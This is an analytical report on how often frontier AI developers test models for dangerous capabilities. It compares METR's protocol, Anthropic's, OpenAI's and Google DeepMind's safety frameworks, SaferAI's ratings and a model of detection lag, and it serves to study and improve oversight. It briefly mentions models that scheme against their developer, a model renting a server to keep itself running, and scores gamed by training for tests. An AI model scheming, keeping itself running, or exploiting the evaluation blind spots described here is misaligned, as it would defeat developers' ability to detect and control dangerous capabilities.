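When to test also depends on the threat. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) recommends testing during training if the worry is theft, before internal use if the worry is a model that schemes against its developer, and before release if the worry is misuse by customers. A thief could steal the weights as soon as they exist, so a test just before release would come too late.

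### Cheap limits for developers behind the frontier

Few small developers can spend a month and $2 million on each evaluation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an adaptable template for companies, lets them start with ordinary benchmarks. A model stays under lighter rules if it scores below a set limit on every listed benchmark and its developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Some benchmarks measure general ability, and their limits are below the best results of early 2024. Others relate to weapons, hacking and AI research, and their limits should be well below the scores of human experts and leading models.

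The template leaves the limits blank but includes reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, a human expert scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 48%. The limit only has to be low enough that a model scoring below it is very unlikely to be dangerous, so a model scoring above it may still be safe.

The developer must also forecast how much training compute would take it over a limit. Suppose its last three models used 1, 2 and 4 units of compute and scored 24%, 30% and 36%. Each doubling added 6 points, so the developer should expect to reach 48% at 16 units, four times the size of its latest run. If it plans a run of that size next year, it has until then to prepare expensive tests and better security. The forecast would fail if the developer improved its models with little compute, such as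 through better training on reasoning. The template partly addresses this by having the developer test again before release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months.

Once a model exceeds any limit, the developer must run a full evaluation and repeat it whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Before training a leading model further, it must also write a safety case showing that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections, and have a third party approve it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development.

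### Two scores when the exact line is unknown

Often a developer can't say which score corresponds to a dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, suggests that the developer could then set a lower and an upper score. Reaching the lower score would trigger a reassessment of the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would also commit to treating a model that reaches the upper score as having crossed the threshold, even if it still has doubts.

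For example, experts might disagree about whether a model becomes dangerous at 50% or at 80% on some test. The developer could reassess at 40% and treat 80% as crossing the threshold. The experts don't have to agree, and the developer can't keep calling the evidence inconclusive as scores approach 100%. But if the 50% figure is right, a model scoring 70% is already dangerous, and the developer only has to reassess it. The proposal would be safer with a deadline, so that a model scoring between 40% and 80% is treated as having crossed the threshold unless the reassessment clears it within, say, 60 days.

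METR's template defines a similar pair of scores. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability, and the "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The indicator is less lenient than Stein-Perlman's upper score, because a best estimate falls within the range of expert opinion rather than at the top of it.

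Stein-Perlman also thinks developers can begin with easier and less expensive tests, provided that these are sure to give a warning before the full test would. A developer can choose between testing more often and leaving a larger safety buffer. In the bicycle example, halving the interval between tests might reduce the largest expected rise from 10 points to 5, and the developer could then raise its warning level from 45% to 50%.

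### Other ways to turn results into a level

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, uses a simpler calculation than METR did. In its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, testers choose a cut-off success rate in advance, such as 10%, and plot the model's success rate at each level of difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to the cut-off.

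The choice of method can change the result a lot. The imaginary model in METR's table solves 10% of the tasks at level 4, so its result under Irregular's method with a 10% cut-off would be 4 to 16 hours. With a 50% cut-off it would reach only level 3, and METR's formula gave it 1.7 hours. The low cut-off suits threats where one success is enough and the attacker can keep trying. METR preferred averages because the threat it considered was a model that had to do dozens of routine jobs in succession. A model that succeeds at each job 10% of the time has only a 1% chance of completing two in a row.

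Irregular keeps its measurements separate from the threat model, which determines what level is worrying. Each threat may have several routes, and each route needs its own combination of skills. A model poses the threat if it has all the skills for any one route. This is clearer than a single total score, in which great programming skill might hide an inability to deceive anyone. The developer still has to find out what each route requires.

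*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers that question more fully. It describes three kinds of assessment, in rising order of cost. A developer can show that a new model scores below an older one that it has already judged safe. If it can't show that, it can test whether the model removes a bottleneck by supplying a skill that attackers currently lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. If the model removes every known bottleneck, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

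For a bottleneck in biology, the Forum suggests setting the threshold at the performance of human experts, especially people with doctorates. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains. The report notes that this assumes help below expert level isn't dangerous. The Forum also advises developers to leave a margin for better elicitation and to consider giving each result an expiry date.

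### Whether the tasks track the threat

All these methods depend on proxy tasks, and a model's success on them may be weak evidence of what it could do in the world. METR conceded in its protocol that human hours are "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety buffer between 3 and 30 minutes would look generous but might disappear with one new model.

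The absolute time horizons are also less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error hardly matters for forecasting progress but matters a lot for a fixed limit, because a measured horizon of one hour could really be 26 minutes or 2.3 hours.

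Real work also tends to be messier than test tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% reliability with what OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability, which may explain part of the gap. Developers could also inflate scores by training for the test, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that they can learn what to practise from published descriptions of METR's tasks.

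A test that exaggerates a model's abilities causes false alarms. These do harm, even though METR meant its protocol as a conservative early warning and some would call errors in this direction safe. If a developer investigates several false alarms and finds nothing, its staff will be inclined to dismiss the next alarm. Inflated scores also leave testers with fewer hard tasks they can use to rule capabilities out.

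The more dangerous error is to clear a model that fails the proxy tasks but could still do the harm. METR's template addresses this by using tasks that are prerequisites for the dangerous capability, so a model that can't do them very likely lacks that capability. For example, a model has to be able to rent a server to keep itself running. But this argument works only for the threat as written, because a human accomplice could rent the server. The Forum makes a similar point about attackers who combine two models with complementary strengths. Once models can do all the prerequisite tasks, as they increasingly can in software, the tasks can no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

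The Forum proposes checking proxies against more realistic tests. If a simulation showed that novices began to succeed with models scoring above 55% on a set of questions, a developer would have some evidence for setting a threshold near 55%. Such studies are slow and expensive, but a developer could run one occasionally and use the questions in between, until new models or tools made the comparison outdated.

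METR has also started to measure some effects more directly. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which is much closer to the real concern than performance on a suite of programming tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion as they could check a score against a published threshold.

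## Testing by compute and calendar: Anthropic's 2023 rule and its successors

Anthropic's rules included a testing schedule six months before METR published its protocol. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 19 September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework from any company. It required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to keep up with fine-tuning and better tools. It also called for a safety buffer, meaning that a model cleared by its testers should need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

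The tests determined which safeguards a model needed. Anthropic groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes in detail. ASL-2 is the baseline and should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 should also keep criminal gangs, terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the model, and withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

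### Why the buffer was larger than the interval

Suppose testers clear a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute. If the buffer is right, the model can't become dangerous before 6 units, and the next test is due at 4. If testers find warning signs then, the developer can still raise effective compute by half before reaching 6 units, so training can continue while testers finish their work and engineers strengthen the safeguards. If testers clear the model at 4 units as well, the same multiples apply from there, with the next test due at 16 units and danger no earlier than 24.

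If the buffer were only 4x, each test would come just as a model might be becoming dangerous, and the results would arrive too late. The scheme therefore depends on the testers' ability to forecast how a model would score with six times the effective compute.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's multiples

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval. The company would test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including every time effective compute more than doubled and at every major algorithmic breakthrough. Staff would also send a monthly report on the risks to the company's leaders and board, who could change how often they received it.

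OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of naming a buffer, and committed to tightening its security if it expected a model to reach "high" risk in any category. Its framework was much less precise about what the tests were meant to find. The sample scorecard listed tests such as whether a model could buy server space or find freelance work, but had "X%" in place of most of the scores.

Google DeepMind set the longest interval in May 2024, when it said it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Albergotti (2024) worded this aim more firmly in the press report *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, writing that the models "will be reevaluated" at those points.

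Google DeepMind also wanted its early warning tests to provide "an adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds. A critical post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, puts this buffer at least at 6x. A buffer of exactly 6x would only match the testing interval, so a model could reach a dangerous level just as its next test came due. Anthropic, by contrast, left a margin for the testing itself.

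### How long each multiple takes

Converting a multiple of effective compute into a schedule requires an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows *g*-fold in a year, it takes 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*) months to grow *m*-fold. At ninefold annual growth, for example, a fourfold rise takes 12 × 1.386 / 2.197, or about 7.6 months.

| Growth per year | Months to 2x (OpenAI) | Months to 4x (Anthropic) | Months to 6x (Google DeepMind) |
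|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 12-fold | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35-fold | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The ninefold rate is an illustration, but the other rows come from estimates by Anthropic. From about 2018 to May 2024, the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms had the effect of a further 2.8-fold increase each year, for combined growth of about 12-fold. By an informal estimate, improvements made after the main training run roughly tripled that rate, to 35-fold. The last row is the rate at which Anthropic would say that AI was dramatically accelerating AI development, with two years of progress at the earlier pace happening in one.

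At 9-fold or 12-fold growth, a three-month test comes due before effective compute reaches any of the multiples, even OpenAI's. Two such tests come due before it has risen fourfold. If progress were steady, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's compute rules would therefore almost never have triggered a test, because the three-month limit would have triggered one first.

But progress at a single company comes in jumps. Suppose a developer's last tested model used 1 unit of compute and its next run will use 16 units, spread evenly over four months. The run passes 2 units after two weeks, 4 after a month, 6 after six weeks and 8 after two months. Anthropic's fourfold rule requires tests after one month and at the end, while OpenAI's twofold rule requires four tests. If the last test took place just as the run began, a three-month rule would not require another until the model reached 12 units,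 twice the level at which the buffer assumes it could be dangerous.

The compute rule is therefore worth having for large runs, but the same example shows a limit to the sixfold buffer. This run takes only two weeks to get from 4 units to 6, and Anthropic later wrote that a full round of testing should take about a month. A company training at this speed would have to test much faster or pause training until the results came in.

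### What effective compute leaves out

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic says effective compute has risen *K*-fold if a new model does as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have done with *K* times the training computation. The company planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

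A weighted mix can hide a large gain in one field. Suppose coding and science count equally and the company averages the gains on a logarithmic scale. A ninefold gain in coding and no gain in science would average to threefold, which is below the trigger, even if the model had become much better at hacking.

A more serious problem is that the measure covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools, which all come later. For example, the Naptime project's scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores without changing its effective compute. As developers have put more effort into later training, a compute trigger can detect a smaller share of progress.

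OpenAI's 2023 framework includes an imagined case of this kind. Staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and now expect hacking risk to reach the "critical" level within six months, once a new model finishes training. The company responds well, with an urgent review and a commitment not to continue training until safeguards are in place. But the doubling rule does not trigger the review, because a new prompting technique uses no training computation.

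Anthropic explained that it had no metric for the effect of later improvements, so it measured them in months. Nobody can dispute whether a calendar deadline has passed, but the interval stays the same whether or not there has been a breakthrough. OpenAI's trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs is better targeted in principle, but someone has to recognise a breakthrough when it happens. A model can also improve through dozens of small changes, none of which would count as a breakthrough.

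### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept to its policy. It reported four shortfalls and said all of them posed minimal risk.

The most recent tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute rises by less than 2% in three days, so the delay hardly matters. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, and that the old policy had been ambiguous about how to measure the interval.

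The review also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons step by step) and best-of-N (testers give the model several attempts and keep the best). Both were well known by then and can greatly change a result. Anthropic believed it had probably not underestimated its models by much, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

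The third shortfall was that Anthropic replaced the 2023 policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without revising the policy, though the text could be read as requiring a revision. The company thought the new tests better measured the intended level, which was the ability to do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It may well be right, but a company should announce such a change when it makes it.

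The last and most important shortfall was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it admitted that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%, and its score has been rising by 6 points with each doubling of effective compute. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings, or 15.5 points, so the warning should come at 44.5%. If thin evidence means the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 12 points per doubling, the right buffer could be anywhere from 8 to 31 points. A warning at 44.5% could then come far too early or far too late. The calculation would not work at all for a skill that appears suddenly.

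Anthropic argued that the risk was small for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions in future. This is a reasonable defence of the models it had in 2024 but a less convincing one of the rule. Without a known buffer, there is no way to tell whether testing at every fourfold rise is often enough to be safe, even though Anthropic could show that it had tested almost on time.

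### The move to six months

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024 and doubled the calendar interval. Anthropic would now carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic said it made the change because the three-month cycle had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

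Under the new scheme, staff first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. If effective compute has risen less than fourfold and six months haven't passed, no further testing is necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can still order it. Otherwise the company should ideally finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month.

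The review offers some support for the change. Anthropic's testers had needed extra days and had still left out standard techniques, which suggests that they were rushed. A weak test that comes back clean is worse than no test if staff treat the result as reassuring. A comprehensive assessment under the new policy also has to do more:

- map the most likely and most serious threats
- show that the model lacks the skills they require
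- match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could afford, using a version of the model without its safety training
- forecast, at least informally, how scores will change before the next round

Anthropic's own growth estimates imply that models improve by the equivalent of a 35-fold rise in effective compute each year, or 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. Testing every three months therefore left plenty of room within the old sixfold buffer, while testing every six months leaves almost none. If the assessment then takes a month, the rise reaches about eightfold by the time the results are in. These figures are rough because the growth rate is an average for the whole frontier and is partly an informal guess. A large training run would also trigger the fourfold rule sooner. Even so, a company that believed both its growth estimate and its old buffer could not have justified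 waiting six months.

Anthropic avoided the contradiction by dropping the sixfold buffer in the same revision, along with a rule on how much computation to spend on elicitation. It called the buffer an aspirational goal that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support. That was honest, but Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests even though it had become less sure of the size of the buffer, and such uncertainty is normally a reason to test more often.

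The revision also removed the requirement to specify tests in advance. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company must instead make a positive case that a model is far enough below each capability threshold. If it can't, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

This is an improvement in one respect, because it places the burden of proof on the developer, so a poor test no longer clears a model by default. But "far enough" has no number. An outsider could have asked whether the buffer was sixfold under the old policy. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is strong enough, and they can seek outside opinions before or after deciding.

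Two of the new provisions could partly make up for the longer interval. If a model is only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until ASL-3 safeguards are ready. This limit is optional, and it helps only if testers can recognise a model that is close to the threshold. If a model already needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic hasn't put in place, the company must pause the training of any other model as soon as that other model becomes equally capable. This rule is strict and easy to check, since it applies at a ratio of 1x.

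A better compromise might have been to run the cheaper, automated tests every month or at every doubling of compute, and to bring the next comprehensive assessment forward if a model scored high. Anthropic's preliminary assessment resembles this, but the policy sets no interval for it and defines its result by effective compute, so a model that improves only through later training can still go the full six months without a comprehensive assessment. The delay that the longer interval adds also depends on how reliably each test detects a dangerous model.

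The timing rules stayed the same in versions 2.1 and 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in March and May 2025. But in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups. This is more realistic, but the next threshold may still be undefined when a model starts to approach it. The six-month rule lasted until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

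### What twelve companies had committed to by the end of 2025

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

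One criterion was how often a company commits to testing its models. The table shows SaferAI's scores beside the companies' rules. Most of the rules are given as reported in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve documents.

| Company | When it tests | Score for frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a 4x rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements | 100% |
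| Naver | Every three months as a goal, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | 90% |
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before release, and at least every six months | 75% |
| G42 | Throughout a model's life, with internal reports at least every six months | 50% |
| Magic | Before release, once a model exceeds the best existing coding performance | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | For a model's first public release, then after a material rise in ability | 10% |
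| OpenAI | For frontier releases, major new agents and significant changes | 0% |
| Meta | At a first checkpoint, with more tests if the model does well enough | 0% |
| Amazon | During training, before release and before major updates | 0% |
| xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere | No timing rule in METR's comparison | 0% |

METR counted nine companies with a rule on the timing or frequency of testing. SaferAI gave only six of them any credit because it looked for a regular schedule, while METR included any statement of when a company tests. Amazon's promise to test "on an ongoing basis" meets METR's definition, but it would be hard to show that Amazon had broken it.

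SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment exists, and Stelling and colleagues say they don't assess its quality. Anthropic received full marks because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and a compute interval, and doubling the time interval had not lowered its score. Naver, a South Korean technology company, came second with numbers close to those Google DeepMind had published in 2024. Naver's three-month interval is half as long as Anthropic's, but it is only a goal and covers only the risk of losing control of an AI system.

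Testing frequency also has little effect on the overall scores. Under SaferAI's weights, the criterion makes up only 1.25% of the total, so OpenAI could score zero on it and still finish second. OpenAI had the highest score, 90%, for matching the elicitation efforts of potential attackers. A company that tests each major release carefully could well be safer than one that runs weak tests every quarter. Readers can't tell from the study which kind a company is, because it covers written commitments and not practice.

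Apart from Anthropic, most companies with firm intervals were not building the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same pattern in other criteria and offered two explanations. Leading developers may have something to learn from the rest, or companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic's experience supports the second explanation, since the company adopted a three-month rule, tried to follow it for a year and then relaxed it. Nobody knows whether Naver would do the same if it had to run full tests on a frontier model four times a year.

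Magic, a coding start-up, offers an example of a rule for companies that have not yet reached that point. If one of its models scores more than 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops models much further. This is a sensible use of a cheap test, similar to METR's template for smaller developers. But because the check comes only at the end of a run, a model could exceed 50% early and keep training for weeks.

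G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves a great deal of work for a company that is behind the leaders. But two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in the dangerous skill being assessed, particularly if the weaker model has had special training in biology or hacking. SaferAI discloses in its study that it helped write G42's framework.

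### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer have fixed intervals

The 2x and 6x rules had both disappeared by the end of 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any new or changed deployment if the model could plausibly cross a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples, quoted in METR's comparison, include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if it is used only inside the company. OpenAI will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk. The clause doesn't specify a number of months or a multiple of compute.

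Google DeepMind made a similar change, dropping its compute multiple and its three-month interval for fine-tuning progress. The timing clause that METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's framework, published in September 2025, requires a risk assessment for a model's first external deployment and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company runs automated benchmarks to determine whether a version qualifies, and may do so when a training run ends.

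There are good reasons to test by event. A release is when millions of people get access to a model. A company that releases a new model every two months will also test more often under OpenAI's current rule than under a six-month clock. Automated tests make this practical, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes using other checks to make sure these "scalable evaluations" measure the right things. Effective compute had also become a worse guide to ability, for the reasons Anthropic gave, so a rule based on it alone would have missed much of the progress of 2025.

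But the company itself must notice and classify an event before it triggers an assessment. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and then improves it every month, and each update adds 3 points to its score on a set of hacking tasks. By July the score has risen by 18 points, but staff may never have ordered a new assessment because no single update was unexpectedly large. OpenAI's general clause about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold could catch this if someone adds up the changes. Anthropic's 2024 rule dealt with the problem more directly. It compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, and it required a new assessment after six months regardless of how much the model had changed.

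Testing on a fixed schedule also catches dangers that arise when the developer hasn't changed the model or its terms of use. Outsiders may publish a better way of prompting a model or connect it to new tools, as they did with GPT-3 long after its release. A rule based on releases and updates wouldn't require the developer to test again in these cases.

It is harder to judge whether the change was a retreat or a sensible correction. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and found that several other commitments had become vaguer, such as those on monitoring models after release. They argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its standards. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog provides both. The growth figures above suggest that its reason for moving to six months is open to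 dispute, but the changelog lets readers see what changed and check the argument against the company's own numbers.

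## How a crossing goes unnoticed: a model of test quality and frequency

When Anthropic chose fewer but better tests, it accepted longer waits between tests in return for a better chance that each one would find a dangerous ability. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model that helps in weighing such trade-offs. They use it to calculate how far a set of tests is likely to underestimate an AI model's abilities, and the likely detection lag, which is the time between an AI model crossing a capability threshold and testers finding out.

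### How many tests produce one estimate

Bova and colleagues place every AI model on a single scale of danger, which in their examples runs from 0 to 10. Nobody can see a model's true position, so testers have to estimate it. Each test checks for one level of danger, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. A test never detects a level above the model's true one, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

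Tests at levels below the model's true level should detect the danger but sometimes miss it. A sensitivity rate, *r*, describes how good the tests are at each level. If the rate is constant, the chance that every test across a range of levels of width *d* misses is e^(−*rd*). If it varies, the area under its curve replaces *rd*. For example, suppose the threshold is at 5 and a model has reached 7, so *d* is 2. At a rate of 0.5, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is e^(−1), or about 37%. At a rate of 2, it is e^(−4), or about 2%.

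The rate also determines the bias, which is the average gap between the estimate and the truth. With constant sensitivity, the gap grows at first and then settles near 1/*r*, which is 2 points on the scale at a rate of 0.5 and half a point at a rate of 2.

### What the simulations varied

Bova and colleagues compared a strong set of tests with a weak one that had a quarter of its sensitivity. They set the threshold at 5, let danger rise by one point per time step, and varied where on the scale the tests worked well. Rates of 2 for the strong set and 0.5 for the weak one reproduce their results. The lags in the table are in time steps and cover only the crossings that testers eventually noticed.

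| Set-up | Strong tests: never noticed | Strong tests: mean lag | Weak tests: never noticed | Weak tests: mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at every level | Almost 0% | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Same drop, with the threshold moved above it | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

When tests are equally sensitive at every level, even the weak tests usually catch the crossing, because more tests can detect a model as it keeps improving. The weak tests do much worse when there are few good tests above the threshold. Their mean lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27, but only because they now miss many of the crossings they would have caught late. A developer that reported only its mean lag would therefore look better after its tests got worse.

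Bova and colleagues also reversed the pattern, with poor tests up to level 6 and good ones above it. The lag grew by about one time step, and the bias before the threshold became very large. By their formula, a model at level 5 would get an average estimate of about 1. Good tests at higher levels can still detect the crossing later, but evaluators would not have seen the model approaching the threshold.

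### Uncertainty and competition

Testers don't know how dangerous the next model will be. If they did, they could put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. Instead, they extrapolate from earlier estimates, and if those were too low, they will aim the new tests too low as well, and the errors will add up. Danger might also rise slowly for several generations of models and then quickly, in which case a forecast based on the slow generations would be much too low.

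The bias therefore grows if testers concentrate on levels near the current frontier, but if they concentrate on a distant threshold, they don't see models approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between the two. They also warn against starting late, because testers then have to build more tests in less time and know less about which levels to target.

In the paper's simulation of competition, developers spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back quickly as market pressure grows. The early spending pays for tests that reach well beyond the frontier, which shrinks the bias for a while. Once models outgrow those tests, the bias jumps just past the threshold, and the chance of ever noticing the crossing becomes very small. The good early record makes this more dangerous because it may persuade people that they understand the risk.

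Bova and colleagues assume the spending cuts, so their simulation shows what would follow from them but isn't evidence that they happen. Testers can fall behind even when they aren't competing with anyone. By May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it said its capacity was limited and it could not promise to cover every model. Competition can also distort the response to a good test. Bova and colleagues describe staff who dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then, close to a deadline, spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, so the short detection lag does no good.

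The numbers are illustrative and not suitable for setting a testing schedule. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive scheming, but could not yet derive sensitivity rates from them. Their mathematics excludes false alarms, which real tests sometimes give. It also uses a single capability scale, which can't represent an AI model that is excellent at hacking but poor at planning, although the worst harms may need both skills. But the general lesson about where to put tests doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it applies to any developer whose hardest test is only just hard enough.

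### Testing more often or testing better

Bova and colleagues measure lag in steps of AI progress, so their results don't show how many months a developer should leave between tests. A simpler calculation, not from their paper, can give a rough estimate. Suppose a developer tests every *T* months, and each test has a probability *p* of detecting a dangerous model, independently of the others. A model can cross the threshold at any time between two tests, so the next test comes *T*/2 months later on average. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to detect the model, and each test after the first adds *T* months. The mean detection lag is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

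| Months between tests | Chance that each test detects the danger | Mean lag in months | Chance that nobody knows after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 9 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 6% |
| 6 | 80% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 6 | 90% | 3.7 | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 7% |

A developer that tests every six months and detects the danger half the time can halve its lag by testing every three months. Keeping the six-month interval and raising the detection rate to 90% reduces the lag slightly more. In the last row, a cheap monthly test that catches a dangerous model only one time in five can match a far better test run twice a year.

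The formula also shows when fewer, better tests can't shorten the lag. A developer that moves from testing every three months to every six needs to raise its detection rate from 50% to 80% just to keep the same lag. If each quarterly test already had more than a two-thirds chance of detecting a crossing, even perfect tests every six months would detect it later on average. Anthropic could therefore have been right to relax its schedule if its rushed tests were poor, but not if they were fairly good.

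These figures overstate the benefit of repeated testing because they assume that each test has an independent chance of detecting a dangerous ability. In practice, developers tend to reuse the same tasks, tools and ideas about how to prompt the model. Suppose that half of all dangerous abilities show up in every test, and the other half never do because they require a tool the testers don't supply. Each test still detects a dangerous ability 50% of the time on average. Testing every six months finds the first half after three months on average, and testing every three months finds them sooner, but neither schedule ever finds the rest.

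A partial blind spot also makes the mean lag much longer. If half of the dangerous abilities have a 90% chance of detection in each test and the other half have a 10% chance, the average is again 50%. But the mean lags for the two halves are 3.7 and 57 months, so the overall mean is about 30 months instead of 9. Bova and colleagues make a similar assumption in their simulations, where an unchanged test that has missed a danger keeps missing it, and only new tests or tests that newly come within a model's reach add information.

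So a developer that tests more often should also vary the tests, for example by bringing in another team with its own tools. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability stayed hidden until Project Naptime changed the scaffolding, and running the original test every week would not have revealed it.

Some dangerous capabilities go undetected only because testers make too few attempts. If a model manages a dangerous task once in a thousand tries, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to predict success over very many attempts from a much smaller sample. It finds that the standard ways of fitting these predictions have statistical flaws, which matter most when data are scarce, and develops more reliable methods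 that need a fraction of the computation. These methods would raise the chance of detection without the developer testing more often.

### Whether warning signs come early enough

Even a short detection lag is too long if the dangerous ability appears soon after its warning sign. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what a developer has to assume when it relies on a safety buffer: the warning sign is a real prerequisite for the dangerous ability, testers can elicit it, and the gap between the two is large enough in both time and compute. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify the last assumption, because no method exists for predicting the size of the gap. A model might also go from having few of the warning-sign abilities to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

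They propose that regulators require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. This standard is demanding, and they acknowledge that developers can't currently meet it. But it would at least make developers state how large a gap they are counting on, which others could then compare with the pace of progress.

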